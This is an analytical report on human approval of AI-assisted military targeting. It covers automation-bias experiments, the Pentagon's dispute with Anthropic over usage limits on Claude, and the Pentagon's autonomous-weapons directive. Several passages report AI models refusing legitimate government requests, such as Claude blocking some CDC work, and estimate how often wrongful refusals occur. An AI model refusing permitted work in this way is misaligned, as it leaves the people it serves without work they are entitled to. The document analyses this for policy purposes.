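*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on whether people change their minds when an AI disagrees with them. The participants were about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they made ten identifications, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answers. The researchers randomised whether the adviser was right and whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

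Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Their likelihood of switching on an AI's advice varied with their familiarity with AI. The predicted probability was 19 per cent for the least familiar, peaked at 29 per cent, and fell to 22 per cent for the most familiar. A broader index of knowledge, familiarity and experience gave a similar curve, rising from 20 per cent to 25 per cent and then falling to 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Other effects were small. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by about three and a half.

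Switching is an imperfect measure of bias because the adviser was sometimes right. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants were right only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Someone with that accuracy has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 invited. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of cases and civilians in 11.6 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but show the same pattern.) Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it had not, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little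 difference to them. Civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. The researchers concluded that cadets were less prone to such errors and had better calibrated trust.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training was the cause, as the researchers themselves say. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 per cent, so the cadets needed advice less. The civilians also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

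Both experiments also leave out much of what makes real approval difficult. Participants made their own identification before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list from Maven may see the recommendation first. Participants also had a picture of the aircraft, and refusing the advice had no consequences for them. A person who relies too much on AI under these conditions will probably do so in a targeting cell, but a person who does well under them may not do well there. The experiments also test for errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about staff who fail to act because the system gave no warning.

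Better software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 recommendations and found them all correct has little reason to expect an error in the next one, and may approve it even if the target is a school.

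The opposite mistake is to reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes as an example and claim that its Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian. The American inquiry does not support that claim, although the crew did disregard the system's correct altitude data.

### Four tests of a real approval

An approval is a real check on a machine only if the approver could have noticed a mistake and stopped the attack. To do that, they need independent information, enough time, freedom to refuse without punishment, and a weapon that stops when they refuse.

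**Independent information.** The approver needs some evidence that did not come from the recommending system or the records it used. Otherwise, an error in either can mislead the approver too. On the officials' account, Minab failed this test. Satellite images and the analyst's note contained evidence that the building was a school, but it apparently did not reach the people who approved the strike. The Australian commander barely passes, because he checked an ally's recommendation by asking the same ally's intelligence staff. An article on The Cove proposes that a legal officer should ask whether the target is lawful on evidence held "independent of the AI", and that some strikes should need a second authority. The second authority would add little if he relied on the same information as the first. Accounts of Lavender conflict. If officers treated its output as equivalent to human analysis,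 they had no independent information, but if analysts used it only to cross-reference sources, they may have had plenty.

An approver needs enough time to find any fact that would change his mind. How long that takes depends on what he has to check, so a fixed number of seconds cannot define it. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm that a tank is still where a drone saw it, but it is not enough to find out what a building is used for. Commanders can make more time for checking by adding staff as well as by delaying decisions. If each of 1,000 targets deserves an hour of independent checking, 25 people could do the work in a 40-hour week. The one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team would need 25 weeks. Lawyers and intelligence staff review targets too, so the real shortage was smaller, but Maven had made it much faster to propose targets and Hegseth had cut the staff whose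 job was to question them.

**The approver should be able to refuse without being penalised.** Sparing a real missile launcher may lead to deaths, and an approver should take that into account. But he should not suffer personally for an honest refusal, through a reprimand, a reputation for timidity or extra paperwork. No public account describes what happened to anyone who questioned a target before the attack on Iran, so outsiders cannot judge Minab on this point. The demand for an overwhelming assault is unlikely to have made questions welcome. The article on The Cove ends by reminding officers of the value of courage and telling them that they can say no. This is good advice, but if officers need courage to refuse, they expect to suffer for it.

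One test of authorisation is whether a refusal would stop the weapon. A system with a human in the loop passes by design, as long as a rejected target does not come back on the next list for a more willing officer to approve. The Minab strike may well have passed, since nothing in the public accounts suggests that the missiles would have been launched if the responsible commander had rejected the school. If the AI initiates an attack and a person only monitors it, silence counts as consent, and the attack goes ahead unless the person stops it in time.

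The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop addresses only the last of these tests. It can be true of a strike in which the human had no independent information and no time to look for any. Küsters and Conradie make a similar criticism of the United States and Israel, where people can formally veto each target but, in their view, institutions and incentives make real control improbable. The evidence for this criticism is better for Minab than for Israel, where the basic facts remain in dispute. Only records could show whether approvers in either military ever refuse, and how long they take.

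### Can AI make the review more careful?

Minab can also be used to argue for more AI in targeting. Human analysts had years to correct the school's record but did not. The one who noticed the changes recorded them where targeting staff would not see them. Software that searches several databases at once might have found that note, and a simple program could have compared the age of the classification with the latest satellite image. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped more AI could help in this way, for example by automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and passing anything odd to a person. The April doctrine likewise says AI will compare data from different sources to test whether it is true.

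Palantir has already built something similar. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target, including inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One anonymous source familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had caught some anomalies, but how many they caught and how many errors they missed is unknown. The idea is still sound. A program checks the 900th file as thoroughly as the first, and a tired officer with a minute for each target may do much better with its help.

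Küsters and Conradie reject the wider claim that AI-enabled targeting reduces civilian deaths. They see no evidence that it has done so and argue that precision does little good if the number and speed of strikes leave people no time to catch mistakes. A hypothetical example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose unaided staff propose 100 targets and get 10 per cent wrong, resulting in 10 wrongful strikes. With AI they propose 1,000 and get 5 per cent wrong, resulting in 50. Each strike is less likely to be a mistake, but there are five times as many mistakes. Whether this is worse overall depends partly on whether the military would have attacked the other 900 targets anyway, by slower or cruder means.

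The case for AI-assisted review is strongest when the software checks targets proposed by people or other systems, uses different data, and can only raise objections. Even then, staff may come to treat a target as safe because the software raised no objection. Some people at Central Command apparently believed that Maven was already checking for old intelligence, and the new functions may make that belief partly true but also strengthen it. Kahn and colleagues cite research from 2025 which found that the most effective designs against automation bias make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. For example, reviewers could look at recent imagery and record what they think the building is before the software shows them its answer, following the order used in the aircraft experiments.

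## Can the company that supplies the AI hold a veto?

A company that builds targeting software is outside the chain of command, but it may still influence what the software will do. Washington reportedly had power over Ukrainian strikes because it supplied something Ukraine could not easily replace, and the maker of an AI model could be in a similar position. In 2026 this possibility led to a legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company whose language model, Claude, is integrated into Maven. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The company answered that it wanted two limits on how its product was used and that military decisions belonged to the military.

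### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says they also allowed weapons development. The military terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which press reports usually call fully autonomous weapons. The ban on autonomous warfare apparently did not cover software that ranks targets for a person to approve, since Claude was part of the Pentagon's Maven system.

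At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

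On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. In his memorandum, quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*, he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a model might not behave as its makers intend.

An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told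 the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement. The war against Iran began on 28 February.

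### Two designations and two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and the difference in wording helped produce opposite results.

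In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside the section 3252 designation on 27 August. The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, government lawyers had backed away from the claim that the company had such access and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. They still argued that Anthropic had lost the government's trust, partly by criticising the Pentagon in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a hearing beforehand, and that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk. She also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with its stated fears. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they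 were "very close here" on a draft contract.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked. She objected to the wider penalties, and also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fall within the law's definition of a risk. A summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gets her position backwards.

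The majority's main point was that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Anthropic deliberately changes how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining every use of Claude by every contractor.

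Henderson took "manipulate" to mean something subversive and deceptive because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She thought Congress had not written the law to punish a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, in the National Law Review, says the majority's reading could reach a software company that cuts off customers who do not pay, or one that sends out updates. The court did not rule on such cases, but it is hard to see how its reasoning would exclude them.

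The two rulings are partly compatible. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that law is narrower. But the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was punishing a critic. The majority found that it excluded a supplier for refusing an essential contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years.

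On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

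### Four powers a supplier might have

A company's "veto" can refer to four different powers. The company might forbid a use in its contract, train the model to refuse it, change the model through an update, or switch the model off remotely. These powers differ in who acts, when they act, and whether the military can carry on regardless.

A contract term is only a promise by the customer. If the Pentagon broke one, Anthropic could protest, sue or stop supplying new models, but the software would still run. Lin described the two limits on the Pentagon as "purely contractual". Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what military users typed. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but the scores did not go to Anthropic and could not change what the model did. Britain had been in a similar position with American cruise missiles, because it had an agreement with the United States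 but no key that could block a launch.

One claim in the record comes closer to an operational veto. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If he is right, the company would have decided on individual operations, possibly while officers waited. But the limit already ruled those operations out, so offering exceptions loosened it. Anthropic would also have had no means of stopping the Pentagon if it had refused an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a part in operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

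Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, whoever makes them. A trained refusal takes effect at the moment of use, without anyone at the company knowing. It is more like an interlock than a veto, because the condition is fixed in advance. Anthropic certainly had this power. In its briefs, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

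The D.C. Circuit gave such refusals much more weight than Lin did. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". This seems to contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce the limits technically, but both can be true if Lin was describing the models the Pentagon already had and Katsas was describing what the company could build into future ones. The public health case is weak evidence about Claude Gov, a different model with looser terms, but it does show that a built-in restriction can block legitimate government work that nobody meant it to block.

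How much an unexpected refusal matters depends on what the model is doing. Suppose that a model wrongly refuses one lawful request in 1,000 and that staff send it 500 a day. If the refusals are independent, the probability of at least one in a day is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.39.

If a model refuses to help staff draft a list of targets, somebody can do the work by hand and lose a few minutes. If it refuses as part of an air defence system with ten seconds left to act, a ship could be lost. Testing reduces the danger. If the model refused one request in 1,000, a tester who sent 3,000 would see no refusals only about 5 per cent of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that the rate is lower. But this holds only for requests like those in the test, and a war is likely to produce different ones.

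Michael also worried about updates, writing that Claude could "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model is static. The company cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Anthropic could therefore offer the Pentagon a more restrictive model in the future, but it could not substitute one during an operation.

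The D.C. Circuit answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is right over months or years. Models improve quickly, and a military that rejects each new version will fall behind, so whoever trains the next version has some influence over that military. But this does little to support Michael's warning about interference in the middle of an operation, because the Pentagon has time between versions to test the new model, keep the old one or go to a competitor.

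The last power is a remote shut-off, which the record shows Anthropic did not have. The company said that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The appeals court's opinion confuses this a little by referring to "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". When a model declines a request because of its training, its maker has not shut it down. Better testing may uncover such refusals, but protection against a shut-off requires control over the computers on which the model runs.

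Lin's finding also depends on how Anthropic delivered Claude. Anthropic handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and had no access to it afterwards. A supplier that runs a model on its own computers and sells access could cut the customer off at any time, whatever its contract allows.

### Section 2(c) of NSPM-11

The White House addressed part of this problem in June 2026, between the designations and the rulings, in a presidential memorandum (NSPM-11) that also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09. Section 2(c) bars any commercial entity from being able to disable, degrade or materially change the AI systems the memorandum covers without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

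The rule covers the ability as well as the act, so a company that kept a secret switch would break it even if it never used the switch. A supplier may still replace or repair a model once officials have agreed. This is close to how Anthropic said updates already worked, with the Pentagon testing each new model before use.

Section 2(c) has less effect on the powers Anthropic actually had. A contract term does not disable or degrade anything, because the software works just as well when the customer is breaking the contract. A trained refusal is harder to classify. Officials have arguably known of it and approved it if the company disclosed it and the government accepted the model anyway, but not if the company concealed it. On this reading, Anthropic could have complied fully with section 2(c) and still kept both of its limits. The "any lawful use" clause, however, would remove them.

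Requiring official approval before a supplier can withdraw or correct its model protects an operation from a company that changes its mind, but it can also keep a faulty model in use. If a supplier discovered after delivery that its model often mistakes ambulances for military trucks, the model would stay in use until officials approved a change. An emergency procedure with a short deadline would reduce that danger.

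### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Since Hegseth's January memorandum, any company signing a new AI contract with the Pentagon should expect the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's relationship with it collapsed.

In a message to his staff on 27 February, which later leaked, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on a very bad day for his own company, and he soon apologised for the message, according to thezvi in *AI #159*. His message is poor evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to, or of whether the layer would work.

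If the layer was software that blocks some requests, OpenAI could have accepted every lawful use on paper and still had more practical power to stop one than Anthropic had. Anthropic had limits on the Pentagon in writing but no means of enforcing them. To compare the two companies, one would therefore need to know not just the wording of the contracts but also whether each model refuses lawful requests, who approves new versions, and whose computers the model runs on.

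### The case against a company veto

The Pentagon's first argument is about democratic authority. Voters choose the President, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress can question them both and cut their budget, but nobody elected Amodei. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority put this in constitutional terms, writing that "in our Republic" balancing the risks is the job of the President and the Secretary. A company's limits may be wise, but its owners could later change them for commercial reasons, or set worse ones, and the public would have no vote.

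The second argument is that a commander has to know before a battle what his equipment will do, and a model that declines at the wrong moment would fail to carry out a proper order. The appeals judges pressed this point at the hearing in May. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

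Limits also need interpretation. The Pentagon and Anthropic might agree on the words "lethal autonomous warfare" but disagree about whether they cover a swarm of drones sent after tanks that have scattered. The D.C. Circuit's opinion refers to a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an operation already under way. Lawyers might settle such questions in advance with one supplier, but that would be much harder for a weapon built from the products of ten suppliers, each with its own terms.

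These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, and Lin agreed that it does not have to. They are weaker reasons to call the company a security risk. The unpredictability that troubled Katsas and Rao is common to language models in general, as the government's lawyers conceded in California. Switching to a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" would not remove it.

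### The case for letting a supplier set limits

Anthropic mainly argued that Claude was not fit for the work. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", not from a wish to second-guess military operations. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be very grave.

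This uses the argument about reliability in the company's favour. A weapon that attacks the wrong target has also failed in combat, as Patriot did in 2003. A maker that knows its product may do this does not help the military by staying silent. Still, the Pentagon might accept the warning and reject the veto. It tests each model itself, and it could decide that an imperfect weapon is better than none. Anthropic's knowledge of its product is a strong reason for officials to listen to the company, but a weaker reason to give it the final decision.

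The company also argued that nobody else was setting these limits. "All lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does, and Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A government might, for instance, lawfully obtain many separate records about a person and use a model to combine them into a detailed account of that person's life. A supplier's refusal matters more when other checks weaken. On weapons, the Pentagon is revising its own policy, and Hegseth had cut the staff who reviewed possible harm to civilians.

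Anthropic also stressed that it was asking for little. Amodei said that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that says in advance that it won't sell its product for a particular purpose leaves the customer free to buy from someone else.

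That freedom also makes the company a poor check on the military. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have known whether the Pentagon kept to the limits. If the Pentagon wanted an autonomous weapon, it could build one with another company's model. A supplier with no serious competitor could restrain the military much more, but the democratic objection to its limits would also be much stronger.

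On the evidence in the two cases, Anthropic had a say over the terms on which it would supply Claude and over how it trained later versions, but it did not have a veto over operations. The Pentagon was still right to worry about dependence, because it allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and a supplier that is hard to replace has bargaining power even if it cannot switch the system off.

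Congress could give both sides much of what they want by writing the limits into law. The limits would then have the democratic authority that a company's terms lack, and they would bind every supplier. The Pentagon could keep its "any lawful use" clause, because a prohibited use would no longer be lawful.

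## Who may authorise, waive or override under current rules?

Most American limits on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. They have less force than limits in an act of Congress, which bind the Pentagon until Congress changes them. The main policy document is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which also sorts weapons by who selects the target. It covers who must approve an autonomous weapon before the armed forces develop and field it, who can skip that approval, and what controls an operator must have. The rules of engagement and the chain of command, not the directive, determine who may order a particular attack.

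### A standard without a definition

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment ...". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Arguably, a commander can exercise enough judgement before the weapon is switched on by knowing how it behaves and choosing the area, the hours and the kinds of target.

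Even people who work with the policy mistakenly think it requires human authorisation. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, claimed that it required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS about the original 2012 version, says he was "simply wrong". The belief survives in official statements. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from NOTUS, quotes a Defense Department official claiming that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. American forces may keep a person in the loop in practice, but a commander who stopped doing so would not necessarily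 breach the directive.

The directive is vague because one rule has to cover both a gun that must hit a missile within two seconds and a drone that searches for vehicles for hours. A duty to approve every shot would have ruled out the automatic setting on Phalanx. As a result, two programme offices can reach opposite conclusions about similar weapons and both claim to comply. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and observed that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. Supporters of the revision liked it largely because it changed so little. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working group to guide officials, but imposed no major new limitations.

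The directive also does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons, so it generally does not cover decision-support software such as Maven. An error in that software can still lead to a missile launch, but the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon do not have to approve the software.

### Three officials, twice

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also agree before fielding. These officials approve a type of weapon rather than individual shots, and all of them work under the defence secretary.

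At the first review, the officials check the design and the plans. They must confirm, for example, that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, that the design takes account of the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second review, they must confirm that tests have shown that operators can use the weapon with appropriate judgement and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Somebody must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's data, use or surroundings that could make it fail.

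An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A minor software correction would not require new reviews, but permission to attack a new kind of target probably would. A programme office that is unsure about a case between these can ask the working group for advice.

Four classes of weapon don't need the senior review:

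- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, because an operator selects the targets.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel, which means equipment such as missiles and drones. Automatic air defences like those on Aegis ships normally belong here.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by attacking only materiel.
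- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. A jammer that disables drones is an example.

Programme offices are supposed to record why a weapon qualifies for exemption, once before development and again before fielding. A regional commander needs senior approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its class. If a system is exempt because it defends an airfield, for instance, the commander would need approval before sending it to hunt for vehicles in enemy territory.

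The exemptions make sense for air defence, where reviewing every system might leave a base unprotected, but they also cover the kind of system with the worst public record. In 2003, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft while performing the kind of defensive task that the directive now exempts. Exempt weapons must still follow other rules on testing and legal review, and skip only the requirement that three senior officials personally confirm the weapon is ready.

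The senior review seems to have gone unused for more than six years after the policy was issued. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Either the military had developed no autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes, or programme offices had kept their designs within those classes to avoid the review. Avoiding the review would not be a failure if it led those offices to keep an operator in charge of choosing targets.

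Compliance with less binding guidance is uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common the problem is. The auditors' director said the principles are in a memo, which is a statement of what the department wants and not an instruction. They carry more weight for weapons, because the directive requires officials to check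 for consistency with the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries who take part in the reviews asks for it. One official's request and the deputy secretary's approval can therefore replace the consent of three officials at each of two reviews. The official who makes the request may be one who would otherwise have needed two colleagues to agree.

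The directive doesn't define urgency, set an expiry date or require the missed review to take place later. But the waiver covers only the senior review and its checklist. The duties to test the weapon, train its operators, obtain a legal review and allow for human judgement still apply, although three senior officials no longer have to confirm that those duties have been met before troops receive the weapon. A unit using a weapon under a waiver also still needs authority for each engagement, or an advance delegation that covers it.

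A waiver is easy to justify when soldiers are dying from a threat that a nearly finished weapon could stop. But the same urgency means the weapon has probably had little testing against that threat, and an outside check would be most useful in that situation. A reasonable compromise would be a waiver that expires after 90 days unless the officials complete the review, but the directive has no such provision.

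Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has also put pressure on officials who refuse or delay approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum he signed on 28 September 2026 to get defences against drones to troops faster. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task force. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the defence secretary's front office. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once lawyers have the information they need.

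The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use, so it does not make weapons easier to fire. It does prevent an office from blocking a request by ignoring it, which is an improvement. But if only refusals require a signed explanation, a busy official with doubts has a reason to approve. Hegseth could correct this by requiring one for approvals too.

### Which overrides the directive covers

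Officials use the word "override" loosely, and the directive treats the possible actions very differently.

| Action | Who may take it | What the directive leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an engagement | The operator of an operator-supervised weapon | How many seconds the operator must have |
| Switch functions off | Trained operators of any weapon it covers | Whether this must still work after launch |
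| Continue beyond the commander's limits | The operator whom the weapon asks | Rank, reasons and any second consent |
| Force release after the weapon refuses | Nobody in particular | Whether designers may allow this at all |
| Field a weapon without senior review | The deputy secretary, on request | What counts as urgent, and when the waiver ends |

The directive's rules on stopping are the most detailed. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. The controls must show the weapon's status and make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself. That last requirement addresses a danger seen with Patriot, whose crews supervised automation they did not fully understand. The Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system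 that behaves in unintended ways.

Only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, have a stop override that works in time. Other autonomous weapons may have a procedure for switching off functions, but it might be useless once the weapon is out of radio range. The main protection is then the rule that the weapon must break off or ask an operator once it reaches the limits its commander set. Those limits may protect civilians well in an empty stretch of sea, but they protect them much less in a town, where a bus can arrive a minute after the last radio contact.

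The directive's option to ask an operator is effectively a release override. For example, a drone may have permission to search a valley for 30 minutes and find a vehicle after 31. If the operator tells it to continue, he has extended the commander's time limit. The rules of engagement may forbid him to do that alone, but the directive does not require him to consult the commander.

The directive has no rule on forcing a weapon to fire after its software has blocked the shot. It requires protection against tampering and against interference by unauthorised people, which should keep outsiders from doing this. But it doesn't address an authorised officer who believes the software has mistaken a target for a school bus and wants to fire. This omission was minor in 2012, when weapons rarely blocked commands, but it matters more now that developers can train models to decline requests.

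### An update that is three months late

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires a review every year after. As of 4 December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to who may approve what. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without releasing it, as the military did with its targeting doctrine in April.

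Trump's instructions leave the drafters much discretion. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and must fit a broader policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The memorandum also calls for controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An official could cite that definition to demand a working stop override on every weapon, or to argue that switching a model off after a bad mission is sufficient corrective action.

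Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the order. Gallego (2026) worried that a compressed timetable would weaken testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allied troops, so that the country hosting American forces would expel them or close its airspace. Tests against ordinary battlefield conditions might not reveal that a weapon is vulnerable to such tricks. He asked for answers by 26 June, including whether the group developing autonomous weapons had anyone working on civilian harm.

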